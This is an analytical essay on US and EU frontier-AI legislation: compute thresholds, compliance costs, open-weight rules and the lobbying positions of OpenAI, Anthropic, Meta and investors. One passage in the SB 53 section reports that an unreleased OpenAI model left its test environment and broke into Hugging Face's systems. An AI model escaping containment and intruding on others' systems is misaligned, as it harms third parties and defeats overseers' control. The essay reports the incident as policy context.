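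The bill would license inspectors rather than developers. A company in the top tier would have to hire an independent organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the company keeps catastrophic risk acceptably low. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days at first and then for 90 days at a time. This power would let the government stop a developer after finding a danger, whereas a licensing agency makes every developer wait for permission. The bill would also override the parts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act that deal with catastrophic risk, which would leave developers with one set of American rules. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*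 (Saxena, 2026) reported that, by mid-September, none of the AI bills that House committees had approved that summer had reached the floor.

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal came closest to true licensing with their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Act would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models for government testing before release. If any American proposal would shut out the leading companies' competitors, it is most likely this one.

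### What it takes to cross a threshold

Engineers estimate the training compute of a language model with a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore uses

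6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is 3.6 times the EU threshold but just over a third of the American one. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the developer would have to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B is close to this example. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that training it took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the largest open American model of 2024 was above the EU threshold and below every American one.

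Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N then counts only the active ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for the model underlying its R1, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Yet the Assembly committee's analysis includes R1 among its four examples of modern frontier models, along with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for which Epoch's best estimate is 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Both therefore probably fell outside the definition of a frontier model in the law the analysis describes. A threshold that excludes such models spares some competitors, but it may also miss dangerous models.

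Governor Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill targeted, or more dangerous. His objection was that the bill covered too few companies, whereas critics of licensing feared that the rules would cover too many.

Rules with a compute threshold also have to specify what counts towards it. Biden's order did not say whether fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model) counted, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), while the AI Act counts both fine-tuning and producing artificial training data. The newer American texts count fine-tuning too. Even so, SB 53 and the RAISE Act seem not to cover a start-up that slightly adapts somebody else's very large model, because their thresholds apply to the computing the developer itself has used or intends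 to use. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines similarly treat a company that modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute.

The EU is also less predictable for small companies because the European Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as having 10,000 registered business users. The Commission has added that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. A small developer with a popular AI agent could therefore face the full rules, which The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) lists as model evaluations, adversarial testing, risk reduction, incident reports and protection against theft. The Commission could enforce these duties only from August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act,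 putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), so there is hardly any evidence of how it will use its discretion.

### How many developers are above the lines

In July 2024 only a handful of models available in the EU had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on the use of such thresholds in regulation, identified only one whose developer had reported exceeding that amount, Inflection-2, and a few that outsiders believed had done so. By mid-2025 Epoch had identified 33 such models worldwide and another 22 that it could not rule out.

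Those 33 models came from 12 developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19, and the others came from Meta, xAI, Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei, Zhipu, Aramco, Mistral and Inflection. Most of these are large companies or had the backing of large companies, but Mistral and Inflection were young companies, and each had two models on the list. The European threshold therefore already covered some of the well-funded challengers that the careful version of the effect claim is about. Only two of the 33 models, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had estimates above the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, though eight had no numerical estimate.

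These counts will soon be out of date. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 103 to 306, and 81 above 10²⁶, with a range of 45 to 148. It assumes that the computing available for AI grows about fourfold a year and that the part used for training is divided among large and small models as it was from 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a different method and projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its scenarios for 2030 range from 61 to 528 models, depending on assumptions about investment, the total number of new models and how many of them are close in size to the largest. Both forecasts rely on Epoch's database, so their broad agreement is weaker confirmation than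 it would be if they used independent data.

Competition depends on the number of developers, which neither forecast gives. Developers in Epoch's 2025 list averaged about 2.75 models above the line. At that rate, 81 models would mean roughly 30 developers. This is a crude guess, and some of the 30 would be Chinese companies that do not sell in America. But it is well above the "handful of companies" that Representative Scott Franklin promised in a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office.

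The number of models above a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, has already grown quickly. Only two models had passed it in 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models*, and developers released more than 40 in 2023. Ball objected to fixed compute thresholds partly because they reach smaller firms as computing gets cheaper.

A threshold in dollars, by contrast, exempts increasingly powerful models as computing gets cheaper. SB 1047 applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. At $2 per chip per hour, the price assumed in the $56 million estimate for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, $100 million pays for about 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At half that price, it would pay for about 3.6 × 10²⁶. The dollar threshold, rather than the compute threshold, would therefore soon have determined who was covered. Critics usually complained that SB 1047, the strictest of the California bills,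 would crush small developers. Its scope makes that unlikely, at least for those who trained their own models.

Legislators could instead define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that about 14 to 16 new models a year would fall within a factor of ten of the largest, and that this number would stay fairly steady. No major law does this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold but gives no formula for doing so. The paper also mentions a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP. In California, a state department will advise the legislature every year from 2027. The FRONTIER Act requires a review every two years and lets the regulator raise the thresholds but not lower them.

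That last provision clearly favours smaller firms. It also means that if better algorithms let someone build a dangerous model with 10²⁵ FLOP, the regulator could not act without a new law. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advise governments to be ready to change what the thresholds measure as well as where they are set.

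### How the rules treat open-weight models

Howard objected to licensing on the grounds that nobody could guarantee a model's safety once strangers could alter it. His objection applies more strongly to rules that require a developer to control its model than to rules that only require the developer to describe it.

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act give open-weight developers no exemption, but most of their duties remain possible after release. A company can publish a framework and a transparency report for an open model as easily as for a closed one. The security provisions cover "unreleased" or "nonpublic" weights, so they guard against theft but do not forbid a deliberate release. Developers can comply with the incident reporting rules even if they cannot see what users do with their copies, because the deadlines depend on what the developer knows. In California the 15 days start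 when the developer discovers the incident, and in New York the 72 hours start when it learns enough to believe that one has occurred. A developer that never hears of an incident has nothing to report, so the government does not learn of the incident from the developer.

The FRONTIER Act is harder on the largest companies. Under the act, releasing a model's weights can require a new transparency report. A company in the top tier would also have to satisfy its verifier that the model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If users can remove the safeguards, a competent verifier would presumably judge the model as it behaves without them. An emergency order would be of little use after release, since it could stop further downloads but not recall existing copies. These provisions could discourage a very large developer from releasing the weights of its best model. They would affect a start-up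 only by depriving it of a model to build on.

SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring developers to be able to shut a model down and prohibiting them from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After complaints that no one could switch off a model on another person's computer, the final text limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled. The prohibition remained, and relying on their own judgement that a risk was reasonable would have been much riskier for developers of open weights.

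The AI Act exempts open-source developers from much of the documentation it requires of other developers of general-purpose models, but they lose the exemption if they make money from the model, according to *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025). They also lose it if the model counts as a systemic risk. The exemption would therefore cover a small, free open model but not a model like Llama 3.1-405B, which is at nearly four times the training compute threshold for systemic risk.

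Qiu and colleagues use game theory to analyse such an exemption. The regulator decides how open a model must be to qualify, and a developer that falls short pays a fixed regulatory cost. Opening the model avoids that cost but gives up subscription revenue, which is larger for better models. So a small exemption may persuade the maker of a middling model to open it, but not the maker of a leading one. The theory can't establish how large the sums are for any actual company, but it does show that rules can encourage openness as well as discourage it.

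Commercial strategy may influence whether companies release model weights more than safety rules do. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that Meta made its Llama weights widely available through 2025, then introduced Muse Spark in April 2026 without releasing its weights. In the paper's model, companies have a commercial reason to withhold information, because disclosure makes it easier for their customers to switch to a rival. OpenAI, by contrast, released open-weight models alongside its closed ones in August 2025, the same month that European duties for general-purpose models began. If those duties were the main influence on such decisions, the two companies would probably not have moved in opposite directions.

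A rule that ended open release would still harm many people. Xu and colleagues cite a count of more than 150,000 published models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone. But an American law would not have stopped Alibaba, a Chinese company, from publishing Qwen. Unless Congress also banned the use of foreign open models, American companies could keep using them after losing domestic ones.

### What compliance costs

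Official estimates of the cost of frontier rules are scarce. The most relevant one came from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which proposed a regular survey in September 2024 to carry out the reporting duty in Biden's order. The bureau expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds for models or computing clusters, and it estimated that they would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the survey. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months' work for one employee, which would cost about $50,000 at $150 an hour. The bureau never finalized the rule. Its estimate also covers only the paperwork, since the order required companies to report the results of their safety tests but did not specify which tests to run.

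Estimates for the AI Act mostly concern a different part of the law, the rules for high-risk uses such as software that screens job applicants. In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that meeting the requirements for a system worth about €170,000 would cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking it, or 5% to 9% of the system's value in total. The consultants who supported the assessment estimated that a company without a quality-management system (documented procedures for how it designs and checks its products) might also have to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. Large manufacturers generally have one already, but a ten-person software company may not, and setting one up would cost it about as much as several employees for a year.

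These figures are a problem for some of the critics, including Ng and Howard, who wanted governments to regulate uses of AI and leave the models alone. The rules on uses cover thousands of ordinary software companies, while the rules on frontier models covered perhaps a dozen developers in 2025. In the EU, the regulation of uses more closely resembles the fixed cost that drives out small firms. European legislators seem to have noticed this burden. A Commission proposal published by the Council of the EU would reduce the registration burden for some providers in high-risk areas. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the amendments of July 2026, shows that the Act's measures to support innovation focus particularly on small and medium-sized companies.

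The thresholds limit how heavy the burden on frontier developers can be. A company at the bottom of the FRONTIER Act's second tier has spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, an average of $333 million a year. A hypothetical compliance cost of $10 million a year, enough to ruin a small start-up, would add only 3% to that. Penalties are a poor guide to the cost of compliance because a compliant company pays none, but their size suggests that some legislators had little wish to threaten developers. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. The FRONTIER Act's penalty of $1 million per violation per day is far more serious.

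According to the RAISE Act's findings, the major developers had already voluntarily adopted and published safety frameworks. A law that requires every developer above a certain size to have one therefore costs the established labs almost nothing, while a challenger has to write one from scratch. Salop and Scheffman described this pattern. The added cost is probably too small to keep anyone out of an industry where a single training run costs tens of millions of dollars, but an expensive testing requirement modelled on what the leaders already do could shut challengers out.

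### What happened after European privacy law

The AI laws are too new to show whether they force firms to close, so the best evidence on how technology rules affect small firms comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that took effect on 25 May 2018. It applies to almost any organisation that handles the personal data of people in the EU and makes few concessions to small ones.

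Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that GDPR led to the exit of about a third of the available apps, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using an economic model of the market, they estimated that users would lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps in the long run, not counting any gain in privacy. The study relies heavily on timing because developers in Europe and elsewhere sell through the same store, which left no unaffected market for comparison. Other changes to the store in the same months might explain part of the exit, though a drop that large is hard to dismiss.

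*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which suppliers more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics before and after the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, took effect. A week afterwards, use of these suppliers for EU visitors had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, and market concentration, measured by the sum of the squares of firms' market shares, rose by 17%. Google and Facebook gained most in relative terms. The overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely.

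The two studies support the effect claim in general. They show that a law with a sincere public purpose can reduce the number of small firms and help the largest, which in this case had not asked for the law. They are weaker evidence about AI, because the GDPR had no threshold comparable to 10²⁶ FLOP. Most apps also cost little to make and earned little, so a modest legal bill could be enough to shut them down, whereas a company that can train a frontier model can afford legal advice. The app study is therefore a reason for concern about rules for AI applications, but it is weak evidence about the effects of rules for frontier models.

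The study of websites is a closer comparison, because the small suppliers lost business through their customers' choices. A website could be liable for what its suppliers did with personal data, so it had reason to keep the best-known ones. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) found in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* that even websites outside the law's reach cut back on such suppliers, and that Google lost less than its competitors. A bank choosing an AI model might likewise prefer a lab with a published framework and an audit report, so a smaller developer could lose business even if a threshold exempts it from both requirements.

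### What happened under airline licensing

Licensing has a clearer record in American aviation. The Civil Aeronautics Board shut out new trunk carriers for decades, but it controlled only flights between states. Airlines that stayed within California could enter routes and set fares without its approval. Levine (1965), in *Is Regulation Necessary?*, found that they charged roughly half as much between Los Angeles and San Francisco as regulated airlines charged on routes of similar length in the East. California's good flying weather and the unusually heavy traffic on that route explain some of the difference. But after Congress ended the board's control of entry in 1978, new airlines appeared across the country. Morrison and Winston (1995), in *The Evolution of the Airline Industry*, estimated that fares were about a fifth lower than they would have been under continued regulation.

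Nobody has proposed that an AI agency should set prices or decide how many developers the country needs, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did for airlines. The board could turn away a safe airline because existing ones already served the route. A separate body, the Federal Aviation Administration, handled safety and had to certify every airline before it could carry passengers. Congress kept that requirement when it deregulated airlines in 1978, and new airlines still entered the market.

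The airline record is therefore much stronger evidence against letting officials decide who may compete than against making every entrant pass the same safety test. That distinction may be harder to maintain for AI, because aviation inspectors had decades of accidents and agreed engineering standards to work from. An agency without a settled test for whether a model is safe would have to use its judgement, and a company it refused could not easily tell whether safety was the reason.

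## How the companies treated bills written by others

If the frontier labs wanted strict rules to keep out competitors, they should have supported such rules when legislators proposed them, which happened several times between 2022 and 2026. The companies' letters and meetings about these bills are better evidence of motive than their executives' testimony in favor of regulation in general, because endorsing a bill means accepting specific duties.

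Entry-barrier capture predicts that a lab will support a strict bill, while corrosive capture predicts that it will oppose one. A third possibility is that the lab sincerely fears AI risk but also has a business to protect, and so accepts some costly duties and resists others. Almost any conduct could fit that explanation, so a lab deserves credit for sincerity only where it supported a measure it had a commercial reason to avoid.

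### OpenAI and the European AI Act

In June 2022, eleven months before Altman asked the Senate to require licences, three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in Brussels. Perrigo (2023) obtained records of the company's contacts with the Commission through freedom of information requests for *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. The draft AI Act reserved its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems, and OpenAI's staff worried that general-purpose models such as GPT-3 would count as high-risk by default.

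OpenAI followed up in September with a seven-page white paper. It asked officials to:

- drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if its text or images could pass as human work;
- let developers update their systems quickly for safety reasons, without first waiting for a long official assessment;
- exempt some uses in education and employment, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions for a person to check.

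The European Parliament's June 2023 version left out the amendment and no longer treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It gave the makers of foundation models a shorter list of duties. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told Perrigo. But Microsoft and Google had lobbied for lighter duties too, so it is hard to tell how much OpenAI's paper contributed. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views. The request about safety updates had a plausible public benefit, since a slow approval process could delay fixes.

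Microsoft and Google wanted the strictest duties to fall on companies that apply AI to high-risk uses. These companies are often smaller than the ones that build the models. Such a rule would favour large developers by moving the cost of compliance to their customers, but it would not stop anyone from building frontier models.

OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels contrasts with Altman's public statements, but less than it first appears. In spring 2023 he toured world capitals calling for global regulation, and in London he said that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, a warning he soon withdrew. He had asked the Senate to license future systems, which is compatible with his company having told Brussels that an existing one was not dangerous. However, none of the requests that Perrigo describes would have added a duty for more dangerous models later. A Commission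 source recalled that at the June meeting OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

### Who supported SB 1047

California's SB 1047 came much closer to giving the labs a barrier against competitors. As it stood in June 2024, the bill would have created a state Frontier Model Division to accredit auditors. From 2028, no developer could have released a covered model without a certificate from one of them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) insisted that this was not a licensing regime, and state officials would not have approved individual models. But developers would still have needed permission from an auditor accredited by the state.

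None of the 39 supporters registered with the committee was a frontier lab. The bill's sponsors were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice and an economic advocacy group. Other supporters included a state council of the service employees' union and several young AI companies. The opponents were mostly trade associations, including the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association, neither of which has an obvious stake in frontier AI.

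One of those opponents, the Chamber of Progress, argued that the bill would "entrench the largest incumbent players". Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* noted that no Big Tech company had publicly supported it. Google opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, IBM opposed it outright and Meta raised "concerns". All the major AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, either lobbied against the bill or belonged to groups that did. Membership is weak evidence of a company's own view, as Transformer conceded, but trade groups let companies oppose a bill without signing a letter.

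The investors made the entry-barrier argument most forcefully. In a letter to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) said that large companies had "armies of lawyers" while start-ups would have to hire expensive outside counsel. The firm expected the bill to handicap small developers "to the benefit of big tech", but it also reported concerns from "nearly every major developer and investor in the AI ecosystem". Both statements can be true if the bill would have hurt large companies overall but hurt start-ups more. If so, the investors were right about the effect, and the bill is evidence against the motive they usually attribute to the labs.

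Some of their evidence for the effect was poor. Andreessen Horowitz claimed that early-stage start-ups routinely exceeded the $100 million threshold, because several had raised more than that from investors. The threshold applied to spending on computing for a single model, not to money raised. The firm also claimed that the law would cover anyone who modified a covered model, but the committee's text defined a developer as someone who did the initial training or a very large amount of fine-tuning. Its concern about future changes was better founded, since the new division could have changed the compute threshold from 2027, though not the dollar threshold.

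Meta's objections matched its business at the time, which included giving away its Llama models. A Meta executive complained to Wiener of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which had less at stake, shared part of this concern and asked Wiener for changes so that the bill would not harm the open-source community. The Markup (2024) found that Meta, Microsoft and Google had said little about the bill's protections for whistleblowers, even in lengthy letters to lawmakers.

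### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

On 23 July Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly that it did not support SB 1047 as written but would if legislators made all the changes it requested. It wanted the state to stop prescribing precautions and to hold companies responsible if a catastrophe occurred. Each developer would have to publish a safety plan but could decide its contents. Wiener amended the bill on 15 August and said that he had taken Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024).

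| Anthropic's request | The bill after 15 August |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Granted, though an existing agency took over its main powers |
| Limit penalties where no harm has occurred | Largely granted, but the attorney general could still seek court orders |
| Remove references to perjury | Granted |
| Let the quality of a safety plan count when a court judges whether the developer took reasonable care | Granted |
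| Delete a duty to charge uniform, published prices | Granted |
| Delete identity checks on large customers of cloud providers | Refused |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents | Refused |
| Protect fewer kinds of whistleblowing | Mostly refused |

Several of these requests are hard to reconcile with a plan to exclude competitors, since a lab with such a plan would not want them exempted from the law. Anthropic proposed letting the state raise the thresholds so that the law would cover fewer models, and it warned that the new division might harm start-ups.

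Anthropic's request to remove the pricing provision, by contrast, gives the claim some support. The provision would have required developers of covered models to publish a uniform price schedule and forbidden anticompetitive conduct over price or access. It was one of the few parts of the bill that protected smaller companies from the labs they bought from. Anthropic wanted it removed because it had nothing to do with catastrophes, which was true. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin attributed the deletion to feedback from start-ups as well as larger companies, but it still suited Anthropic, which sold access to its models.

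Anthropic's liability proposal would have made a developer with an inadequate safety plan share responsibility for a disaster even if somebody else had partly caused it. This could have been expensive for Anthropic, but a company that privately thought a catastrophe very unlikely would have expected to pay almost nothing. The proposal is therefore better evidence that Anthropic trusted its own precautions, or preferred liability to supervision, than that it believed in the danger.

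People disagreed about how much the amendments weakened the bill. Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* reported that the bill was weaker after Anthropic's suggestions. Russell Wald of Stanford told the Los Angeles Times that the changes served "to appease a couple of leading AI companies" and did little for academics or open-source developers. Wald overlooks a rule that anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model would have no duties under the bill. Some amendments also made the bill stricter. Developers would have to publish their safety plans, and Calvin, whose organisation sponsored the bill, pointed to new binding rules for auditors and penalties for those who knowingly misreported.

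This is the clearest case of a lab asking for lighter duties and a legislator agreeing. It meets Carpenter and Moss's requirement of effective action by industry better than the European case does. Whether it was capture depends on whether the deleted duties would have made the public safer. The bill's sponsors continued to support it without those duties.

### OpenAI's opposition and the veto

Anthropic and OpenAI both sent letters about the amended bill on 21 August. Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain of this. Newspapers reported this as support, which was a fair summary, though the letter also listed several remaining objections. Anthropic said compliance was feasible for companies like itself and expected the bill to largely exempt smaller ones. This may simply describe the bill's thresholds, but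 a suspicious reader could see it as describing a barrier to entry that Anthropic could manage.

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill. It argued that weapons and national security were matters for the federal government, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that engineers might leave California. It instead supported three federal bills, which would have given congressional backing to the government's AI Safety Institute, widened access to research computing and paid for AI education. As the company described them, none would have required a lab to do anything. The letter did not mention the licensing agency that Altman had proposed fifteen months earlier.

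The LessWrong essay *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* asked whether OpenAI would support the same bill if Congress passed it and federal agencies enforced it. If so, its objection really was to state regulation. The essay also challenged people who had said that SB 1047 would give OpenAI a permanent monopoly to withdraw that claim now that OpenAI opposed the bill. They did not have to withdraw it entirely, because a company can misjudge its interests. But according to Ghaffary (2024), OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz both had registered lobbyists working on the bill, so a careless mistake by OpenAI seems unlikely.

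Elon Musk supported the bill, according to CalMatters (2024), although his own AI company, xAI, was training models large enough that it would soon apply to them. Former OpenAI employees who had become whistleblowers also supported it. Musk is the best example of a lab owner who accepted binding rules, but his legal and personal feud with OpenAI makes his motives unusually hard to judge.

Trade associations, the bill's firmest opponents, wrote in the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix it. The legislature passed the bill anyway, and Newsom (2024) vetoed it on 29 September.

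Newsom's reasons only partly matched the companies'. He rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" while Congress did nothing, and he disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve. But he shared the industry's concern for innovation, and opened his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The companies had wanted a veto or a weaker bill, so the outcome is consistent with corrosive capture, but members of Congress and academics had also written to Newsom asking for a veto.

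### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. One of its three leaders, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, had opposed SB 1047. In the group's report, Bommasani and colleagues recommended a "trust but verify" approach without endorsing any bill. Wiener then wrote SB 53. His office said on the California State Senate website that the bill put into law what the leading companies had already promised to do voluntarily.

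In August 2025, OpenAI proposed that California presume that any company that had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI complied with the state's rules, according to PYMNTS. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code. Three years after lobbying to narrow the European rules, it cited them as a reason for California not to add its own. In an accompanying post, OpenAI (2025) asked readers to imagine the Space Race if Californian industries had been tangled in separate state rules. Avoiding duplication is a legitimate aim, and the code did contain duties similar to those in SB 53. But the proposal would have left California dependent on European officials to enforce them.

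Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three weeks before Newsom signed it. It said that the requirements "would formalize practices" it and many other labs already followed, and that without a law, labs might cut back on safety to compete. It also asked for more detail about tests, power for regulators to update the rules, and attention to powerful models that the compute threshold might miss. Andreessen Horowitz again complained that start-ups would suffer, although the law exempted almost all of them from its main duties.

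Anthropic's two endorsements are not fully consistent. In August 2024, Anthropic called it essential to give companies an incentive to make their safety plans effective. It warned that transparency alone could let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in 2025, lacks that incentive because it leaves the quality of the plans to the companies. Anthropic may have decided that a weaker law was better than another veto, and it may also have liked a law that placed almost no burden on it.

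OpenAI moved toward supporting stricter state rules after an accident in July 2026, when one of its unreleased models left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The next month OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 with monitoring during training and better cybersecurity. On 9 September it endorsed four more state bills, according to Nair (2026), including one that required independent risk assessments and another that set standards for AI auditors. In 2024 it had opposed a bill with compulsory audits. The new measures would cost OpenAI money, and monitoring during training might slow its research. Its support for them is the best evidence since 2023 that it is sincere about wanting regulation, though the accident also gave it an obvious reason to be seen asking for rules.

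### New York's RAISE Act

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Bommasani and colleagues noted that month that the bills under consideration in New York and Illinois shared the goal of annual third-party audits. Jack Clark of Anthropic said that the company had taken no official position but thought the RAISE Act too broad and feared that it might threaten smaller companies. Assemblymember Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, denied that it would threaten them. A lab that wanted to burden small rivals would probably not have raised that objection, unless it disliked the bill's duties for itself and was using a popular argument against them.

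Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. The changes cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and removed a ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. As in California, the labs responded more favorably to the lighter version. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed it and asked Congress for a national law.

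### Preemption and the political committees

By then the larger dispute was over whether states should regulate AI at all. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to exempt companies from state AI laws if they worked voluntarily with the federal government. In May the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on enforcing such laws, and lobbyists for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon urged the Senate to keep it. Altman testified to the Senate that month and hardly mentioned safety, according to Goldman (2025) in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*. Amodei opposed the moratorium in *The New York Times* as too blunt and proposed a federal transparency standard. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws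 in court.

The labs' support for federal preemption of state AI laws counts against the claim that they want regulation to keep out competitors. Complying with fifty sets of rules would add fixed costs that large companies can bear more easily, so a lab that wanted to exclude rivals should have welcomed the patchwork of state laws that OpenAI complained about. Preemption does not always weaken regulation. The FRONTIER Act of 2026 would override state rules on catastrophic risk but replace them with stricter federal duties. The 2025 moratorium had no such replacement, and companies that supported it were asking for fewer rules, not just uniform ones.

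The dispute then moved into elections. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, a political committee that started with more than $100 million and favoured a single national framework. Brockman gave his own money, so his donation is not proof of OpenAI's policy. The committee's first target was Bores, who was running for Congress. Meta set up its own committees for state elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group led by two former members of Congress that supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

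This alliance fits poorly with the usual account, in which the labs want rules and start-up investors resist them. If state safety laws protected OpenAI from Andreessen Horowitz's start-ups, OpenAI's president and those investors should have been on opposite sides. They may have allied partly because Andreessen Horowitz owns a stake in OpenAI, as Transformer reported. But the alliance also matches Carpenter and Moss's suggestion that firms unite more easily to seek fewer rules than to seek a barrier that helps only some of them.

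Anthropic's $20 million donation is harder to interpret. The company may be paying for rules it can afford to follow, as its opponents believe, or supporting a cause it believes in, as its defenders say. Either motive would explain the donation, so what Anthropic asked legislators to put in the bills is better evidence of its intentions.

### Positions compared

A dash means that the actor had no prominent public position.

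| Bill | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Andreessen Horowitz | Independent groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2022–23 | Asked for narrower high-risk rules | – | Asked for lighter duties on large AI providers | – | – | Digital rights groups criticised the changes OpenAI sought |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed | Asked for changes, then cautiously favourable | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed | Safety groups sponsored it; open-source groups asked for changes |
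| SB 53, 2025 | Asked to count the EU code as compliance; in 2026 asked for a stronger law | Endorsed, and asked for more | – | Called it a positive step after signing | Objected | Safety groups supported it |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | Welcomed the final version | Called an early version too broad; welcomed the final one | – | – | Opposed | Safety groups supported it |
| State-law moratorium, 2025 | Had asked for relief from state laws | Opposed | Lobbied for it | Lobbied for it | Supported | Safety groups opposed it |

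### Which motive fits the record

The entry-barrier reading fits the record worst. In 2024, the three largest American developers, OpenAI, Google and Meta, opposed SB 1047, a bill that included a system of accredited auditors. This contradicts the claim that labs welcome regulation because it excludes rivals. It does not show that they would oppose a rule designed to exclude rivals, since SB 1047 put its costs on the leading developers, and a lab might well support a rule that put them on others.

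Corrosive capture better describes what OpenAI did up to 2025 and what Google and Meta did throughout. The companies repeatedly asked for narrower duties or relief from state law, and they often got what they wanted. Most of this evidence, though, concerns what they attempted. Some independent open-source groups also shared one of Meta's reasons for objecting.

Anthropic doesn't fit either reading neatly. It weakened SB 1047 and then judged the weakened bill worth having, though it would have been easier to join the rest of the industry in opposing it. It also opposed the moratorium, which would have freed it from state requirements. However, it has usually supported rules close to its existing practice, and safety advocates complained that the draft federal bill it circulated in 2026 was too weak.

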